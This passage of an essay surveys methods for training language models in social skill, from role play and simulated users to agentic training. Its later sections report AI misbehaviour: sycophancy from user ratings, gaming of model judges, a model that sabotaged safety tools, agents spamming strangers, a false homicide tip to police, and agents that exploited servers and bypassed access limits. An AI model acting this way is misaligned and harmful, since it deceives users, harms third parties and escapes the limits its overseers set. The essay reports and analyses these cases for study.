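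The training doesn't seem to have made Mistral pushier. On the 14 hardest tasks, human raters scored the best trained version 1.91 points higher than the original on relationships and 1.11 points higher on following social rules.

### How one line earns its reward

Wang and colleagues kept or discarded whole conversations, so a clumsy line in a successful one still became an example to copy. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, instead gave each line its own reward. After a conversation between two GPT characters, GPT-4o read the whole of it and judged how much each line had contributed. The reward for line t is

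rₜ = G × Aₜ

where G is the goal score for the conversation and Aₜ is the line's contribution, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the newcomer declines dinner, the colleague cheerfully drops the subject, and the newcomer gets a goal score of 8. If GPT-4o rates the remark about the sister's visit at 1 and an awkward joke at 0.5, the remark earns 8 and the joke earns 4. In a conversation with a goal score of 3, the same remark would earn only 3, even if rated 1. GPT-4o also rated how much each line contributed to the relationship and to finding out new information. The researchers put the three ratings on a common scale and averaged them.

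Because these rewards are available only after a conversation ends, the researchers trained a reward model to predict them from the conversation so far. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, the model they wanted to improve, first to imitate GPT conversations and then using the reward model's scores for lines it wrote.

This method is less interactive than it sounds, because the reward model scores each line before the partner responds. Partners' reactions influence the training only through the earlier conversations, from which the reward model learned what tends to work.

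The training still depended on those reactions. When GPT-4o rated each line without seeing what came after it, reinforcement learning based on those ratings left the goal score on the hard tasks at 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 that Qwen had reached by copying alone. With ratings based on the whole conversation, the score rose to 7.81. A line's value evidently depends a good deal on what happens next, as supporters of learning by taking part would expect. But GPT-4o found out what happened next by reading a transcript, so the result also suggests that written conversations contain useful information about reactions, if the training method can extract it.

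The results also depended on how the researchers divided credit among the lines of a conversation. When every line received the whole conversation's goal score, Qwen's score fell to 5.61, well below where it had started. The model could, however, get better at reaching its goal without being rewarded for it. Training on the relationship ratings alone produced a goal score of 7.24, compared with 7.21 for the goal ratings alone. At least in these tasks, looking after the relationship was an effective way for the character to get what it wanted.

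### When models grade models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o supplied the rewards in these two studies and also graded the results. A model trained this way may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even if its social conduct doesn't improve.

That seems to have happened in the first study. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the best version of Mistral almost as high as itself for goal completion, at 5.71 against 5.89, but human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4's scores were 1.42 points higher than people's for the model it had helped to train and only 0.64 higher for itself. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between GPT-4's scores and people's grew during training.

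Yu and colleagues also asked people to grade their models. The comparison includes a version of Qwen trained by the earlier SOTOPIA-π method.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for each line, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for each line, including relationship and information | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters agreed that the new method was better, but their scores improved by 0.48 points, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4o's. Adding relationship and information to the reward raised the human scores by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's scores were too generous, but they still separated better conversations from worse ones, and they correlated with the human scores more closely for the last model than for the other two.

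Yu and colleagues argue that the model had not just learned to exploit its judge. The improvement also appeared with five different partners and five different judges, so the model is unlikely to have learned only GPT-4o's peculiarities. But all five judges were language models, which may share preferences that people lack. For instance, models tend to hedge even when they praise excellent work, and a judge that does the same may not mark another model down for it.

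With GPT-4o as the partner, the small trained model scored 7.17 on the hard tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o itself (6.97). On the full set of tasks it scored 8.31, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42).

Less is known about how far the skill carries over to other settings. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which presents a later training method, points out that researchers had tested three earlier methods only on SOTOPIA's own tasks. Those tasks are also mostly single conversations, whereas colleagues deal with each other repeatedly. Practising only single conversations doesn't teach a model that an excuse stops working if it is used every month. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put models through a long series of interactions and found that their goal scores declined over time, while people continued to do well.

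### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Most preference training rewards a model for its next reply. This discourages questions, because a rater who sees only that reply may prefer a confident guess to a question that doesn't yet help the user. That could be one reason models so rarely ask what a user means.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to reward a reply for its later effects. After the model writes a reply, a simulated user answers it and the conversation continues to its end. The researchers do this several times, score each complete conversation, and use the results as the reward:

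reward ≈ (1/K) × Σ S(cₖ)

Here cₖ is the kth version of the conversation, S is its score, and K is the number of versions.

To take an invented example, the newcomer asks a chatbot for a note declining dinner with a colleague. The chatbot could write one using a visiting sister as the excuse, or first ask whether the newcomer has turned this colleague down before. If it writes the note, three simulated conversations might score 9, 3 and 3, because in two of them the newcomer has already used that excuse and loses patience with the revisions. If it asks first, they might score 7, 8 and 6. The averages are 5 and 7, so training would make the chatbot more likely to ask first. A rater who saw only the first reply might well have preferred the note.

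On three kinds of task, including writing documents, the trained model did 18.5% better than the comparison models on average, and language models judged it 46.3% more interactive. More importantly, in a test with 201 people, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

This is better evidence of transfer than role play has produced, because the model trained with simulated users and then helped real ones. It also suggests that training can correct the habit of answering too early, which was one of the clearer gaps in conversation. But the people in the study wanted help with a task, and only their satisfaction counted. A chatbot could satisfy the newcomer with a note that offends the colleague. To train it to avoid this, the simulation would have to continue until the colleague had read the note, and the score would have to include the colleague's reaction.

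### Partners who are too easy to please

Role play and CollabLLM both depend on models simulating people, and two studies from 2026 found that models do this badly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or made ambiguous requests. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback, while real people distinguished between aspects of an agent's performance.

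*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and also found a large difference. The simulated users left out some common kinds of behaviour and did things that real users don't. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards a more realistic mix of behaviour.

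Neither study trained a model with these simulated users, but doing so could leave gaps. A model gets no practice at finding a second excuse if its simulated colleague always accepts the first, and it can't learn to notice irritation from a colleague who never sounds irritated. Such training could make a model polite and fluent but leave it weakest at what is hardest to learn from text, such as interpreting a curt answer or a message that gets no reply.

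The simulators' agreeableness is slightly odd, because Rai and colleagues found that models predict too much confrontation when asked how people react to bad behaviour. Perhaps a model trained as a helpful assistant stays agreeable when it plays somebody else, even if it predicts that other people would be harsher. If so, a base model might be a more realistic partner than an assistant, though harder to control.

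Immersed learners, in contrast, meet people who are tired, busy or not very interested in them. These encounters are unpleasant, but learners need to be able to handle them.

### Ratings from real users

Developers can avoid the problem of unrealistic users by learning from real ones. ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

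According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

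A small invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering reply 2 points more. If training adds the two signals with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply comes out ahead:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, although neither signal has changed. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can turn even a small advantage into a large change in behaviour.

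OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests were likely to miss a fault that raises those ratings. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

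The case suggests but doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the ratings, which would have been the obvious way to check.

Still, users' ratings share two weaknesses with other raters' judgements. They can come too early, since somebody who sends an angry message on a chatbot's advice may regret it only after giving a thumbs-up. They also leave out other people's reactions, such as those of a colleague who sees through the newcomer's excuse. OpenAI acknowledged the timing problem in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions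 with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

Real users are more varied than simulated ones, but averaging their ratings hides which group each person belongs to. A model trained on those averages learns what pleases people in general and little about the norms of a particular office.

### Practising hidden rules

Developers could also train a model directly to work out an unfamiliar group's rules, a task it does poorly. Li and colleagues, who built the café, tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can interpret pictures. They divided their 50 rules into 33 for training and 17 for testing. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the four families of rules, such as those about queues or doors, and then tested it on unfamiliar rules from the same family.

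The training used snapshots from the café. Each showed what had happened up to a certain moment, and the model had to answer a question about it. The researchers tried four kinds of exercise:

- Norm selection: pick the group's rule from a list.
- Compliant action: choose a move that the rule allows.
- Norm judgment: decide whether somebody else's proposed move breaks the rule.
- Action and judgment: do both of the last two.

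The model gave several answers to each question, and training made an answer more likely if it scored higher than the others on average. After 200 rounds of training, the model had improved at the exercises. The researchers then tested it in the café itself, with a rule it had not seen. As before, success meant reaching both goals without breaking the rule.

| Training | Share of goals reached | Episodes with full success |
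|---|---|---|
| Action and judgment | 44.1% | 7 of 51 (13.7%) |
| Norm selection | 33.3% | 2 of 51 (3.9%) |
| Compliant action | 43.1% | 1 of 51 (2.0%) |
| Norm judgment | 23.5% | None |
| No exercises | 23.5% | None |

The 51 episodes include three for each of the 17 unfamiliar rules. The combined exercise may have worked best, but seven successes are too few to be confident. Compliant action mostly taught the model to reach its goals. The model reached nearly twice as many goals as before, but almost always broke the rule along the way or missed the other goal.

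More importantly, watching other characters barely changed the model's beliefs about a rule, either before or after training. This is surprising for norm judgment, since the exercise consists of evaluating other people's moves. The model apparently learned to answer questions about others' behaviour, but not to use that behaviour as evidence without being asked. Similarly, models in the group chats could often work out a norm once they had a hint that it mattered.

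Li and colleagues suggest that teaching this skill may take new training methods, but they acknowledge that their model was small, which limits the conclusion considerably. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in more than half of its episodes without these exercises, so general ability seems to matter much more than 200 rounds of practice on snapshots. The same exercises might teach a stronger model more, because it could already follow what was happening in the café.

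The experiment also wasn't a full test of immersion, because the model trained on records of what had happened and never faced consequences for its own answers. Training it in the café, with a penalty after each mistake, might have produced a different result. Li and colleagues did train simpler programs that way, from scratch and separately for each rule, and these succeeded in at most 12.7% of episodes in the familiar café and 2% elsewhere. But those programs started without any knowledge of the world, so their failure is weak evidence about how a language model would do.

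### Rewards for finishing a task

Agentic training gives a model a lot of practice on many kinds of tasks, but the feedback usually comes from software. A program can easily check whether an email was sent, but not whether the recipient was glad to get it. If such reactions never affect the reward, training does little to teach the model to consider them.

Rewards for completing tasks can nevertheless change how a model behaves towards people. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained in coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. It is harder to establish whether ordinary agentic training has milder effects of this kind. The best-known evidence comes from incidents involving finished models.

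### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and thanked him at length for his contributions to computing. Pike responded in a public post that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

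Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the agent's logs. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code and typed the message over several sessions. It then checked that it had clicked "Send", that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It recorded the act as complete and began looking for its next recipient. In the log entries that Willison quotes, the agent never considers whether Pike would want to hear from it.

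The email shows that a message can be well worded and still reflect poor judgement. It was courteous, specific and full of the compliments that usually make up positive politeness, but the agent was not in a position to send such a letter. People take a note like this as a sign that somebody has taken the trouble to write, and Willison argues that thanks from an AI system can't be meaningful. The email also took up the time of a stranger who had not asked to be part of an experiment.

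A language model's training text contains countless thank-you letters from people, but presumably very few from AI agents to strangers, let alone with the strangers' reactions. The agent may therefore have applied a norm for people to a case where it doesn't fit. The same words from a grateful student would probably have been welcome, so supporters of separate standards for AI could reasonably cite this case.

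According to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails. After complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, they began planning acts of kindness that people could opt into. But Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison's readers that the organisers had also instructed the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, so the agents may have been following an order rather than learning from a sanction. Either way, the complaints did not change the underlying model, so another copy of Claude Opus 4.5 would have learned nothing from them.

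The incident also cannot show that agentic training was to blame. The organisers chose the goal and supplied the email accounts, and for months they had not told the agents to leave strangers alone. Agents in the project had previously sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. A person told to perform as many kind acts as possible might also have started sending form letters. Carefully checking the Sent folder is what we would expect from a model that has learned to confirm that tasks are complete, but it would also be sensible for any agent using a clumsy interface.

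### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for reporting information about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website did not contain a description.

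Anthropic's instructions told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. A person with the same instructions would hardly need to be told not to lie to the police about a murder. The model would almost certainly have called a false tip wrong if asked, so it probably knew the norm but did not apply it while working on something else.

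The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the message as spam and that it never reached investigators. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world effects.

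The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around a restriction when it should stop because it can't complete the task as instructed. Rewarding models for finishing tasks might produce this kind of fault. In a typical exercise, a model earns a reward only if it finishes the task, and it earns the full reward even if it got around a restriction, unless the developers have thought to penalise that. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had used similar terms to describe more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers. It attributed them partly to a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

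The false tip fits this explanation less well, because nothing was stopping the model from completing its task. It could have chosen a harmless task, such as counting the cases on the page. The model may instead have treated the website as a practice copy. Agents often train on imitation websites, where submitting a form affects nobody, and the vague message resembles text typed to test a form. If so, the model failed to notice that real people would receive the tip. Nobody has tested this explanation.

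Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which suggests that it considers training at least part of the cause. It has also added protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic describes a classifier that blocks certain actions during tests, such as attempts to break out of the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking an action can prevent harm, but it doesn't teach the model why the action was wrong.

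Both incidents became public because something went wrong, and nobody has reported how many similar tasks ended without a complaint, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents misjudge people. They do show that models with extensive agentic training can still make social mistakes that a sensible newcomer would avoid. To find out whether the training makes such mistakes more or less common, researchers would have to test the same model before and after agentic training. They could have both versions perform acts of kindness for volunteers, then ask the volunteers which ones they appreciated. They could also train a further version with those reactions as part of its reward.

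### Ingredients, gains and transfer

The table compares the five kinds of training. Only the second has evidence that practice with simulated people improves interaction with real ones, and none has been shown to teach a model to learn a group's norms by watching its members.

| Kind of training | Advantages of living abroad that it supplies | Measured gain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play between models | Practice with feedback, and varied situations but similar partners | Higher goal scores, with people seeing about half the latest improvement that GPT-4o saw | Holds for new tasks and other models as partners; little evidence beyond SOTOPIA |
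| Reward for the whole conversation | Practice with feedback, from simulated users who are often too agreeable | Users 17.6% more satisfied and 10.4% faster | Holds for real users on practical tasks; effects on third parties unknown |
| Ratings from real users | Feedback from varied people, usually before they see the consequences | Good results in small user tests, but more flattery | Failed in general use, though the ratings may not have been the main cause |
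| Exercises on hidden rules | Records of a group's norms, and practice with feedback | Full success in 13.7% of episodes, up from 0% | Slight for new rules of the same family; no better at learning from others |
| Agentic training | Practice with feedback from software, and varied tasks | None measured for social conduct | Unknown; incidents show that mistakes remain but not what caused them |
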